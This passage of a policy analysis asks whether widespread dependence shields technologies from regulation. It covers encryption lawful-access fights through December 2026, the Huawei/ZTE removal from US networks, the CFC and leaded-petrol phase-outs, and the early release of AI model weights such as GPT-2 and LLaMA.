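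Little is known about how either government used its powers in this period. British notices are secret, and none concerning encryption became public before the order to Apple in 2025. Australian police forces reported fewer than 20 voluntary requests and no compulsory notices by mid-2020. Companies may have complied with voluntary requests because a compulsory notice could follow, so these figures may understate the law's influence. But they do not show that the Act gave police access to any encrypted service.

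Governments adopted and kept both Acts after encryption had become standard, which refutes the strong claim about political viability. The evidence fits the narrower claim better. Australia imposed duties on providers but, on paper, protected the function that people relied on. Britain gave its government the power to weaken that function, but did not show in these years that it could use this power against a large foreign company. Both laws were probably easier to pass because the firms with the most to lose were American, so fewer organised groups at home stood to lose.

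### Paying for a way in

The method that ended the San Bernardino case became routine. Specialist companies find flaws in phones that the manufacturer has not yet fixed, and sell police a tool or service that exploits those flaws to unlock the phone. By 2020 at least 2,000 American police agencies had bought tools for extracting data from phones, according to Upturn, a research group that opposes their wide use. Some of these tools can unlock a phone, and others only copy data from one already unlocked.

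The software industry preferred having police buy tools to unlock phones over a mandate. When Attorney General William Barr demanded access again in July 2019, the industry's trade group, BSA, said that police should work with companies on better ways around encryption (Corrigan 2019, *Barr Calls For an End to 'Warrant-Proof' Encryption*). A mandate changes every phone, while a purchased tool costs money each time and works only when police have the phone, so they have some reason to save it for cases that matter. But the seller has to keep secret the flaw that the tool relies on, which leaves everyone else's phone unrepaired.

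Tools for breaking into phones also made individual cases less persuasive. In December 2019 a Saudi air force trainee killed three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, and Barr publicly pressed Apple to help unlock the gunman's two iPhones. The FBI got into both without Apple's help the following May, so Barr could no longer cite them as phones that nobody could open. Wray complained, fairly, that this had taken months and that the technique would not work widely.

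None of this helped with messages in transit, where there may be no phone to seize. PBS's *U.S. attorney general says encryption on digital devices creates security risk* (2019) reports that Barr also complained about encrypted messaging apps. In October 2019, he and ministers from Britain and Australia asked Facebook not to extend end-to-end encryption across its messaging services without a way for police to read the content. Facebook refused that December.

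## Lawful-access orders and bills, 2021 to December 2026

Facebook, by then renamed Meta, went ahead anyway and in December 2023 turned on end-to-end encryption by default for personal chats on Messenger. A year earlier Apple had introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most of what a customer keeps in iCloud, including phone backups, which police could previously get from Apple with a warrant.

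Britain, Canada, France, the European Union and the United States have all since sought to keep or regain some access to encrypted data, and as of 5 December 2026 none of the five disputes was settled. Commerce depended on encryption long before these disputes began, so governments plainly keep seeking access after a technology becomes infrastructure, though it is less clear how much they can still get.

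### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers working for China had broken into AT&T, Verizon and other American carriers. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon. According to the newspaper, the hackers might have reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. The White House later counted nine affected carriers.

In November the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that police had requested under court orders. The theft of that information could be the most damaging for counter-intelligence, because a foreign government could use a list of tapped numbers to learn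 which of its agents the FBI had noticed.

American officials then recommended the kind of encryption that the FBI had complained about for a decade. On 3 December a CISA official urged Americans to use encrypted messaging and calls, and two weeks later the agency told senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. The FBI's official instead recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for encryption that a provider can open for a court.

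The Salt Typhoon hackers copied data connected with court orders, but officials have not said publicly that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems or used them to listen to calls. An advisory that American and allied agencies published in August 2025 describes the group exploiting known flaws in routers and other network equipment, and someone who controls a carrier's main routers can copy traffic without touching a wiretap system. The public evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than that of the many opponents of lawful access who cite the hack as proof that spies will get in through systems built for the police.

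Repealing the 1994 wiretap law might therefore not have kept the hackers out, though it would have left them less to find. The Greek wiretapping scandal of 2004 and 2005 is better evidence against built-in access, because those attackers used the wiretap function itself. But Salt Typhoon strengthened the case for end-to-end encryption however the hackers got in, because an intruder in a carrier's network cannot read messages that the carrier cannot read.

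### Britain's orders to Apple

In January 2025, a month after CISA's advice, the British government secretly served Apple with a technical capability notice under its 2016 surveillance law. The Washington Post revealed the notice in February and reported that it covered Apple's customers worldwide.

Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British customers rather than build a way into it, so that it would hold the keys to their backups and could answer a warrant. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have complied in effect. If the order was worldwide, Apple can have complied only with the British part. Apple's messages and video calls remained end-to-end encrypted in Britain.

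The American government objected. President Trump said the demand was like something one hears about with China. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review. In August 2025 she announced that Britain had dropped the demand. Britain soon made a narrower one, aimed only at British users, and by August 2026 Apple was challenging it before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026).

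The Investigatory Powers Tribunal is the only British court that can hear certain national security cases. Ministers had refused for almost two years to confirm or deny that any notice existed. Apple argued in September that their refusal made meaningful public discussion impossible (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Challenges UK Secrecy Over iCloud Encryption Order*). On 19 November three judges ruled that the government had not shown that confirmation would damage national security, and they stated that the government had given Apple a notice. Their judgment, *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026), also covers a parallel case that the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty brought with two individuals.

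The judges have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and expect to do so in the first half of 2027. Customers outside Britain could still switch on Advanced Data Protection as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community.

A government spokesperson defended the notice by pointing out that a judge can already authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and said the notice only requires Apple to maintain its ability to help. The comparison is fair for backups, because Apple held the keys to every customer's backups until late 2022 and still holds them for customers who never changed the default setting. But the notice affected far more people than a warrant to search one house would, because millions of British customers who were not suspected of anything lost the option of stronger protection.

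Dependence does not explain why Britain narrowed its demand, because British customers relied on encryption as much as American ones did. Only the Americans, however, had another government to complain on their behalf. Dependence may better explain why Britain targeted Advanced Data Protection, which was off until a customer turned it on. Someone who lost it could still bank, shop and send encrypted messages. A notice against the default encryption in WhatsApp would have affected far more people. But notices are secret, so nobody outside government and the companies can be sure that Britain has never issued such a notice.

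### Canada's Bill C-22

Canadian police can get a warrant for messages or customer records, but most companies have no legal duty to be able to deliver them. The existing rule, a licence condition from 1995, covers only voice calls, according to the Government of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2026). Some of the failures the *Backgrounder* describes happen because a company has no secure way to send the data in a usable format or cannot retrieve it in time. These are delivery problems, like most of those the FBI documented in 1994, and companies can solve them without weakening encryption.

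The government introduced Bill C-22 in March 2026, after an earlier attempt called Bill C-2. Its second part would create two kinds of duty:

- **Regulations for "core providers".** Cabinet would decide which classes of company count, probably starting with telephone and satellite companies, and what each class must be able to do.
- **Ministerial orders.** The public safety minister could order any electronic service provider to develop a particular capability. The order could be confidential and last up to two years, and the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent watchdog, would have to approve it first.

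Core providers might also have to keep metadata, records of who contacted whom, when and from where. The March text allowed up to a year, which the House of Commons reduced to six months. The rule would not cover the content of messages, web-browsing history or social media activity.

The bill's encryption clause, which the Commons added, resembles the American one of 1994. A company has to decrypt something only if it supplied the encryption and holds the key. Signal, a messaging app run by an American non-profit, supplies encryption but holds no keys, so the clause would protect it from an order to decrypt.

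The bill forbids any measure that would create a "systemic vulnerability", but the definition leaves out risks that affect only people who are already under a warrant. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told senators that this exclusion left room for orders to build access into a product (*Three Fixes for Lawful Access*, Geist, 2026). Suppose the minister ordered a messaging company to build a way to add a police officer invisibly to a suspect's chat, as two officials from the British intelligence agency GCHQ proposed in 2018. Each use would affect only the suspect and the people in that chat, but the code would be in everybody's app, and someone might find another way to trigger it. The definition does not make clear whether that risk is systemic.

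Both the police and technology companies dislike the compromise. The head of Ontario's provincial police called encryption "a significant sticking point" and said the bill would leave officers hindered in preventing and solving crime. Nearly two dozen companies and industry groups said the bill could still force them to weaken encryption (Geist, 2026, *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?*). The public safety minister described encryption as off limits except for a "minor opening" in extenuating circumstances.

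Experts also disagree about Canada's Bill C-22. Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026), in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part I*, call the bill contentious but long overdue, and argue that Canada needs a lawful-access regime. Khoo, Robertson and Israel (2026), in *(Un)forced Errors*, an analysis for two organisations that oppose the bill, object that it would let the government impose any obligation on any electronic service provider. They want the offending parts withdrawn.

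Critics of the bill lost most of the votes. The government cut short the debate (Global News, 2026, *Liberals dismiss 'tinfoil hat' privacy fears as lawful access bill passes*), and the Commons passed the bill on 18 June. In November a Senate committee heard concerns from Apple, Google, the Canadian Bar Association and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, while police groups urged senators to pass the bill without further change (Geist, 2026, *No Compromise*). The committee adopted 11 amendments, eight of them with the government's support. The most important of the three that the government did not support would require every obligation to be necessary and proportionate. Another tightened the definition of systemic vulnerability but kept the exclusion for people under a warrant.

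The government refused to narrow the metadata retention rule. Officials told the committee that limiting it to records companies already keep "would undermine one of the key goals of the legislation", according to *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026). A company that collects very little about its users could therefore have to start collecting more. Bill C-2 had contained no explicit retention rule, yet the new bill's Senate sponsor called retention its essential part. The government may have held to the rule because records of whom people talk to become more valuable to investigators as encryption hides more of what people say.

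On 3 December the full Senate debated an amendment to stop the government from using Part 2 of the bill to make providers decrypt information or weaken any electronic protection. One opponent argued that the amendment would erode powers police had sought for two decades, and that it was unnecessary because the bill did not affect end-to-end encryption. Asked how it could be both, he answered, "I obviously believe it can." Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that senators rejected the amendment by 49 votes to 13 and passed the bill by 58 to 6. The bill now returns to the Commons, which must decide whether to accept the Senate's changes.

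Another senator defended the encryption clause by asking why Canada should expect less of Meta, Apple and Signal than the United States does. But Geist points out that Canada has borrowed the American wording and applied it to messaging services, which Congress left out. In 1994 Congress also authorised money for carriers' old equipment. The Canadian minister may compensate a company for complying with an order, but the bill does not provide compensation for core providers that have to follow the regulations (Song and Graham, 2026, *Bill C-22*).

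Signal has told both houses of Canada's Parliament that it would leave the country rather than compromise its service. If the bill becomes law and the government uses it to demand such a compromise, Canadians would find out how much they depend on the app. Most would probably find moving to WhatsApp an annoyance, but losing Signal could be much worse for a journalist with confidential sources.

### France and article 16 bis

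French deputies have declined both to require backdoors and to forbid them. While debating a law against drug trafficking in 2025, they rejected a measure to give investigators access to encrypted messages. During that debate, senators responded to the idea of backdoors by adding article 16 bis to a separate cybersecurity bill. The article prohibited anyone from forcing encryption providers to deliberately weaken their security, for example by creating a master decryption key.

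France's bill to protect its hospitals, power grid and transport from cyberattacks included an article on encryption. A National Assembly committee approved and broadened the article in autumn 2025, but the whole bill then stalled for months because of it. Several members of parliament blamed the intelligence services, which strongly opposed the article, according to the parliamentary television channel LCP in *Loi sur la cybersécurité* (2026).

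The government eventually offered not to propose any measure to weaken encrypted messaging before the end of the parliamentary session if deputies removed the article. On 10 November 2026 the deputies deleted it by 69 votes to 37, with one abstention, as Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *Loi Résilience*. Only 107 of the 577 deputies took part.

Interior Minister Laurent Nuñez argued that the article was too broad and would outlaw intelligence techniques that French law already allows. This objection to the wording is serious, because agencies do lawfully intercept communications and a court might have struggled to distinguish an existing technique from a deliberate weakness. But Parliament could have narrowed the article instead of deleting it. MacSouverain's *Chiffrement, deux démocraties, deux façons de le fragiliser* (2026), a critical blog post, notes that the minister's assurance appears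 in no legal text. A presidential election is due in spring 2027, so the assurance may not hold for long.

Deleting the article gave the police no new power. On 17 November the Assembly passed the rest of the bill by 464 votes to 64, according to Lampions' *L'Assemblée a tranché* (2026). Deputies and senators now have to agree on a common version, according to LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026). The Senate's negotiators could still try to restore the article.

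### The European Union and scanning for abuse

Child-protection groups are concerned with how abuse is detected. A wiretap helps only once the police have a suspect, but many investigations of online child abuse begin when a company notices an image and reports it. If companies can't see the images, the police may never find a suspect. Sharing an old image also harms its victim again.

The available figures suggest this loss is real, but they do not measure it well. The American clearinghouse that collects companies' reports received 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a new way of combining related reports, and the clearinghouse linked another part to the spread of end-to-end encryption. The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of cases, because many reports concern the same viral image and some contain too little information for the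 police to act on.

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let a court or independent authority issue a "detection order" requiring a company to search its service for known images of child sexual abuse, new ones, or attempts by adults to groom children. The proposal made no exception for end-to-end encryption. Because the company cannot read messages encrypted this way, the practical way to comply would be for the app to check each picture on the sender's phone before encrypting it.

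To detect known abuse images, the app calculates a short fingerprint of each picture and compares it with a list of fingerprints of abuse material. The fingerprint is designed to stay nearly the same if someone crops or compresses the picture, so two unrelated pictures can occasionally match. If a service carries ten billion pictures a day and the test is wrong once in a million times, it would flag 10,000 innocent pictures every day. Software that tries to recognise new images or grooming has to classify the content instead of matching it to a list. At one error in a thousand, the same traffic would produce ten million false alarms a day.

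A second objection is that, even if the test never made a mistake, a government could add the fingerprint of a political cartoon to the list. The app would search for it in the same way, because the phone has no way to determine what a fingerprint depicts. Apple faced both objections in 2021, when it announced a plan to check photos being uploaded to iCloud. The plan required around 30 matches before a person would review an account, to make false accusations very unlikely. Researchers nevertheless soon produced unrelated images with matching fingerprints. Apple paused the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022, on the same day it announced Advanced Data Protection.

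The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to keep end-to-end encrypted messages out of the regulation. The member states argued for two more years before agreeing, in November 2025, on a version without compulsory scanning, which Germany had opposed. It let companies continue the voluntary scanning that a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules had allowed since 2021. It also included a clause protecting encryption, but critics still worried that requiring companies to reduce risks would push them towards scanning. Negotiations were continuing in Brussels on 12 November 2026, according to MacSouverain.

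The Commission's separate plan for police access, a roadmap from June 2025, covers metadata retention, cross-border interception and better tools for examining seized devices. The Commission also promised a 2026 study of technical ways to reach encrypted data, and new decryption equipment from 2030 for Europol, the EU's police agency. Better equipment would extend the American practice of paying for a way into individual phones.

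### STOP CSAM in the American defence bill

Congress may soon pass a law that works through the civil courts, the STOP CSAM Act (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). In July 2026 Senator Josh Hawley announced that he had added the act to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Congress is likely to vote on the final bill in the week of 7 December. Mullin (2026) warns in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* that the final bill could still contain the act. Mullin works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposes it.

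American law already makes it a crime to knowingly possess or distribute this material, and online services must report it when they learn of it. But a 1996 law shields the services from most lawsuits over what their users post. The act's 2025 Senate version would let victims sue a service that knowingly or recklessly hosted the material or helped others spread it. Supporters argue that companies that don't fear lawsuits have too little reason to look for abuse, and that victims deserve compensation from businesses that ignored it.

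The 2025 text does not forbid encryption, and a company would not be liable merely for using it. But a court could consider encryption as evidence along with the company's other conduct, and the company might then have to prove that it could not have removed the material without breaking its encryption. Large firms can afford to argue that in court, but small messaging services might drop end-to-end encryption to avoid the risk. Nobody knows how many would, because that depends on how judges interpret "recklessly".

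The defence bill is also a convenient way to pass such a measure. Congress passes a defence bill every year, and members have little chance to remove a single part at the end, so the measure can become law without a separate vote on encryption. Canada's government limited debate, and France's settled the matter in a compromise before the vote. In all three countries, procedure partly achieved what persuasion had failed to achieve in the 1990s.

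### From banning encryption to working around it

The measures differ most in what they would require a company to do.

| Form | Main example | What it would do to encryption | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ban on encryption that police cannot open | French drug-trafficking amendment, 2025 | Make messaging services provide access | Deputies rejected it |
| Secret order to one firm | British notices to Apple | Remove an optional feature in one country | Hearing on legality expected in early 2027 |
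| Duty to keep a capability | Canada's Bill C-22 | Spare companies without keys from decrypting, but perhaps not from redesign | Back in the Commons |
| Liability for content | STOP CSAM Act | Make encryption a legal risk | In the Senate's defence bill |
| Scanning on the device | EU proposal of 2022 | Leave encryption in place but inspect pictures first | Member states dropped compulsory scanning; talks continue |

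Dependence has probably helped to change the form of lawful access, though it has not blocked it, since the demands that would have weakened default encryption for everyone have fared worst. France rejected general access and the EU's member states gave up compulsory scanning, while Britain got an optional feature removed. Canada's bill is close to passing with a clause that protects companies that don't hold the keys. This is roughly the pattern to expect if dependence protects the function people rely on but not the companies that provide it.

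The pattern may have causes other than dependence. American pressure narrowed the British order, and German opposition decided the outcome among EU governments. Engineers' objections also mattered, though their effect is hard to separate from that of dependence.

The votes in Ottawa and Paris are harder to reconcile with the idea that encryption is now politically safe. Lawmakers in both places refused to write a firm protection for encryption into law after ministers or the police warned that it might interfere with existing or planned powers. In Canada's Senate, the protection won no more than 13 votes despite support from the country's business lobby and the world's largest technology companies. Legislators seem unwilling to break encryption outright, but they also want to keep the option of asking for more access.

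These laws are easier to enforce against companies that want to stay in the country. Apple and Google have staff, shops and revenue in Canada, so the government can enforce a fine against them. Signal has much less to lose by leaving, and its code is public, so determined users could keep running it or a copy. A capability rule would therefore work better against people who use mainstream services, including most criminals who take no special care, than against suspects who plan ahead.

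## Embedded technologies that governments restricted anyway

Encryption is a single technology, so its history cannot show whether dependence protects technologies in general. Governments have ordered other products out of phone networks, refrigerators and cars that already relied on them. The most recent American example is network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

### Huawei and ZTE in rural America

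In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that China could use equipment from Huawei and ZTE to spy on American networks or attack them, which Huawei denied. AT&T and other large carriers avoided Huawei, but many regional carriers bought its equipment (The Wall Street Journal's *In U.S. Brawl With Huawei, Rural Cable Firms Are an Unlikely Loser*, 2018). This was legal, and the equipment was good and cheap. *With U.S. Restrictions on Huawei and ZTE, Where Will Rural America Turn?*, an article from the think tank CSIS, puts Huawei's prices 30% to 50% below its rivals'. Rural carriers often bought the equipment with federal subsidies (the Benton Institute's *Huawei helped bring Internet to small-town America*).

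A few places in the United States depended heavily on Huawei, though the country as a whole hardly did. Huawei made 80% of the network equipment of a Colorado carrier with 110,000 customers, and around 75% of the equipment at Union Telephone, which serves nearly 40,000 mobile customers in four western states, according to Fierce Network. But Huawei had only 1.5% of the North American market for mobile radio equipment, and the four largest American carriers used none of Huawei's, according to a November 2019 order by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), published in the Federal Register (2020).

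The government tightened the rules in steps:

- In August 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying the equipment.
- In November 2019 the FCC stopped carriers from spending its subsidies on it. They could keep what they had and maintain it with their own money.
- In March 2020 Congress told the FCC to set up a programme to reimburse small carriers for replacing it.
- In December 2020 the FCC required carriers that take its subsidies to remove it, as Braverman, Browne and Mark (2021), in *Let Her Rip! FCC Adopts Remove-and-Replace Rules*, explain.

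The FCC's leverage came from the subsidy fund, worth about $8.3 billion a year, which carriers in thinly populated areas could hardly do without. A rural carriers' association asked the FCC to apply the 2019 rule only to new equipment, and the FCC refused. It also refused to exempt contracts that carriers had already signed, because an exemption would have defeated the purpose of the rule. Carriers also objected that they had not had fair notice, and the FCC replied that public concern about the two companies had been apparent since at least 2010. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2021.

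No known attack through the equipment preceded the rules. The carriers were too few to block them, and most asked for money instead of fighting the removal.

### What the removal cost

Officials estimated the cost three times before any large-scale removal began.

| Estimate | Total | Divided among | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC order, November 2019 | $0.64 to $1.79 billion | 32 to 53 carriers | $40 to $45 million per network |
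| Carriers' reports, September 2020 | $1.84 billion | 52 carriers | $35 million |
| Approved costs for small providers, July 2022 | $4.70 billion | 126 applications | $37 million |

The 2019 total is lower than its average implies because the FCC assumed carriers would have to replace only half to three-quarters of the equipment. The 2020 figures are from TLP's *FCC Estimates $1.84 Billion Cost to Rip and Replace Huawei/ZTE Equipment* (2020), and the 2022 total from the Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2022).

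The cost per network hardly changed, and officials were wrong mainly about the number of networks. Some companies filed more than one application, so 126 overstates the number of carriers, and Congress had widened eligibility in the meantime. Even so, eight years after its own warning, the government seems to have badly underestimated how far the equipment had spread.

The averages also cover a wide range of estimates. The Colorado carrier said that replacing its Huawei equipment would cost $360 million, or about $3,300 per customer. The FCC found this suspiciously high because it was three times the next-highest estimate and 60 times the lowest.

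Congress had provided only $1.9 billion in December 2020, so in July 2022 the FCC could promise small providers just 39.5% or so of their approved costs. On average, that was roughly $15 million towards a $37 million job. Many carriers stalled, and Union was still running its Huawei equipment in April 2024 while it waited for Congress, according to Fierce Network's *Union Wireless reckons with its Huawei LTE gear*. Some rural carriers had already switched off older 3G service for lack of money, which ended emergency calls in some places. CSIS blames inadequate funding for the closure of two carriers.

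In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC repaid the loan after a June 2026 radio-frequency auction raised $3.57 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*. Taxpayers still bore the cost, since the auction money would otherwise have been theirs. The cost came to about $15 per American, too little for anyone to organise against.

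Most small providers had until 8 May 2026 to finish removing the equipment. By 15 June, they had certified complete removal for 53 of the 126 applications, or 42%, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The share of equipment removed is probably higher, because carriers with unfinished projects had removed some of theirs. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims by then, less than a third of the money available. About 35% of the providers that filed updates reported trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier.

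The FCC granted rip-and-replace extensions to 26 companies in May (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026) and to four more later. It told those four that it expected to grant no further extensions (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*).

Checking the work has also been difficult. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that a Utah provider paid $11,000 after admitting it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its old equipment. The restrictions are still expanding. In October 2026 the FCC blocked a dashboard camera and a video transmitter because they contained chips from a Huawei subsidiary (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*).

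The strong claim fails here, but this was not a hard test, because carriers could also buy the radio equipment they depended on from Ericsson and Nokia. The government restricted two brands and left the technology in place. The weak claim holds up better. The removal order passed the Senate unanimously, but dependence on a few thousand radio masts left the work less than half finished 14 years after the warning. That is why the House Homeland Security Committee cited the case in November 2026 when it wrote about Chinese AI models.

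### Refrigerants and petrol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a harder test, because governments restricted the technology itself. CFCs cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light.

The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, when makers of deodorant could switch to other propellants or pumps. Refrigeration had no comparable replacement for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for one in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, because the alternatives would cost several times as much and no law required anyone to buy them. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, whose first signatories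 agreed in 1987 to halve their use of CFCs in about a decade. DuPont had resumed its research by then, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

In refrigeration, the prospect of a ban on CFCs did much to create the replacement, so the availability of a substitute does not fully explain why governments could ban them. The companies that stood to lose CFC sales were also well placed to sell the replacement.

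Later amendments ended CFC production for nearly all uses by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. Consumers in rich countries paid higher prices, and their governments paid into a fund that helped developing countries convert their factories. The rules mostly limited production, so people could keep a CFC refrigerator until it wore out. Smugglers supplied CFCs to owners of old air conditioners in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, largely because of illegal production in eastern China.

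Governments took much longer to restrict lead in petrol. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. After workers making the additive died in 1924, New York City and several other places banned the fuel, and in 1925 public-health experts warned at a federal conference that it would slowly poison the public. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for prohibition, and sales resumed. Hardly anyone depended on leaded petrol yet, which suggests that low dependence alone is not enough to get a technology banned for good.

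By the early 1970s nearly all American petrol contained lead. Regulators then restricted it, which the cities had failed to do. The car industry had helped to invent leaded petrol, but carmakers now needed catalytic converters to meet new pollution limits, and lead ruins converters. From the 1975 model year, most new American cars therefore required unleaded fuel. Older cars could keep using leaded fuel while they lasted.

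Evidence of harm grew at the same time. Surveys in the late 1970s found that lead in Americans' blood fell along with lead in petrol. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90% in under a year. It let refiners that cut faster sell their unused allowance to others. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

| Case | Who depended on it | Substitute | Who paid | First warning to phase-out |
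|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE, United States | Small, mostly rural carriers | Other makers' equipment, at a higher price | Taxpayers | 2012 to unfinished: 14 years so far |
| CFCs | Almost every household with a refrigerator | New refrigerants, developed under threat of a ban | Consumers, and rich countries' governments | 1974 to 1996 in rich countries (22 years), 2010 in poor ones (36) |
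| Leaded petrol, United States | Most drivers | Petrol refined differently, for a cent or two more per gallon | Refiners and drivers | 1925 to 1996: 71 years |

Collingridge's dilemma explains the history of leaded petrol better than dependence alone does. In 1925 governments could have restricted it easily, but there was little evidence that it harmed the public. Sixty years later the evidence was overwhelming, and restricting it had become somewhat expensive.

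### What encryption lacked

Under all three restrictions, people could still make phone calls, keep food cold and drive. Restrictions on encryption could not preserve its use in the same way, because encryption that the police can open protects data less well. Replacing Huawei equipment was also meant to make networks more secure, whereas critics of key escrow argued, with good evidence, that escrow would make them less secure.

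The American government retired one deeply embedded encryption technology, DES. In 2001 it adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher with keys of at least 128 bits, and in 2005 it withdrew DES as a federal standard. Banks had resisted the NSA's classified replacement for DES in the 1980s, but they had much less reason to object to a stronger cipher that anyone could inspect. Dependence on DES slowed the change but did not prevent it, and bank systems kept using a strengthened form of DES for years.

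The number of producers mattered as well. Four American companies made the lead additive, and a fairly small group of chemical firms made most of the world's CFCs. Cipher machines also came from a small number of producers in the 1950s. Once DES was public, any competent programmer could write encryption software, although a few companies now control the apps and phones that most people use.

Compensation worked for Huawei's customers because their radios had a known price. It also worked for telephone companies in 1994, when Congress promised to pay for changes to their old equipment. A government could likewise pay a software company to build in police access. But it could not easily compensate the users, because nobody knows in advance whose messages a thief would read or how much those people would lose.

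All three cases used staged deadlines, but these do not seem to be enough on their own. The Clinton administration set a two-year deadline for key recovery in 1996, and the policy still failed.

Huawei was also vulnerable because its shareholders, engineers and factories were in China. Its American customers wanted cheap equipment and had little reason to defend the company once someone else offered to pay for the replacement. American encryption vendors, by contrast, could appeal to their own members of Congress. The British and Australian encryption laws, like the Huawei rules, fell mainly on foreign firms. But governments also restricted the products of DuPont and the lead producers, which were influential domestic companies, so a foreign target makes restriction easier but is not necessary.

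### The cases that nobody studies

These examples are famous because the technology was removed, or nearly was. The successful restrictions had substitutes and staged deadlines, but failed ones may have had them too. Restrictions that officials considered but never proposed are even harder to count, because they leave little record. If dependence prevents restrictions mainly by discouraging officials from proposing them, a list of attempted restrictions will understate its effect.

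The result also depends on when someone draws up the list. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but an appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not shown that milder rules would fail. For the next three decades, the asbestos ban would have counted as a failed restriction. In 2024 the agency banned the one type still imported into the United States, when few industries used it.

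Comparing uses within a single case avoids some of this bias, because the law and politics stay roughly the same while the substitute varies. The United States banned CFCs in aerosol deodorants in 1978 but allowed them in some asthma inhalers until 2013, because each replacement drug and device needed testing. Under the Montreal Protocol, which also covers CFCs, American strawberry growers won exemptions for the fumigant methyl bromide until 2016, more than a decade after the general deadline. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and in 2024 Congress required airports that sold it to keep selling it until 2030 or until an approved unleaded fuel is available there. In all three examples, the exemption lasted where the replacement was poor, even when there were few users.

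Huawei's position in other countries allows the opposite comparison, because the equipment and the substitutes were the same but the level of dependence differed. In 2020 Britain, where Huawei supplied roughly a third of mobile radio equipment, gave carriers until the end of 2027 to remove it from their 5G networks. Germany relied on Huawei for more than half of its 5G radio equipment, by one consultancy's estimate. In 2024 it agreed with its carriers that they would remove Huawei from the core of their networks by the end of 2026, but could keep its antennas if they replaced the software that manages them by the end of 2029. The rules were weaker where dependence was higher, as the weak claim predicts. But Germany also sold far more to China than Britain did and had more to fear from retaliation, so comparing three countries cannot separate the effects of dependence on Huawei from those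 of dependence on Chinese customers.

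## Rules on AI model weights, 2019 to 2025

Neither the United States nor the European Union stopped any developer from publishing AI model weights between 2019 and 2025, and the one American export control on weights did not cover published ones. If dependence makes a technology hard to restrict, weights should have been easy to restrict in their first years, because hardly any business relied on a downloadable language model in 2019. Even in 2024, a company that used one could often switch to a hosted model, or to another developer's weights, without rebuilding much else.

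### GPT-2 and LLaMA

The first attempt to hold weights back came from a developer. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly small research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI at first released only a version with 124 million parameters because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

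By August two graduate students at Brown University had built their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI published the original, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Either the danger was never serious or the model was too weak and awkward to be worth misusing, and the episode doesn't show which. In 2020 OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private and sold access to the model on its own servers. RedMonk (2026), a software analyst firm, treats OpenAI as the standard example of a developer whose release policy changes from model to model.

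In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept spreading. Within weeks programmers were running the smallest model on laptops, and a Stanford group had turned it into a passable chatbot for less than $600 by fine-tuning it (continuing its training on new examples).

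Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, later listed both GPT-2 and LLaMA as staged releases (*2024 NTIA Response* (2024)). LLaMA fits that description only loosely, because its weights leaked before Meta had chosen a second stage. In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, and let anyone use it commercially, except that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed permission.

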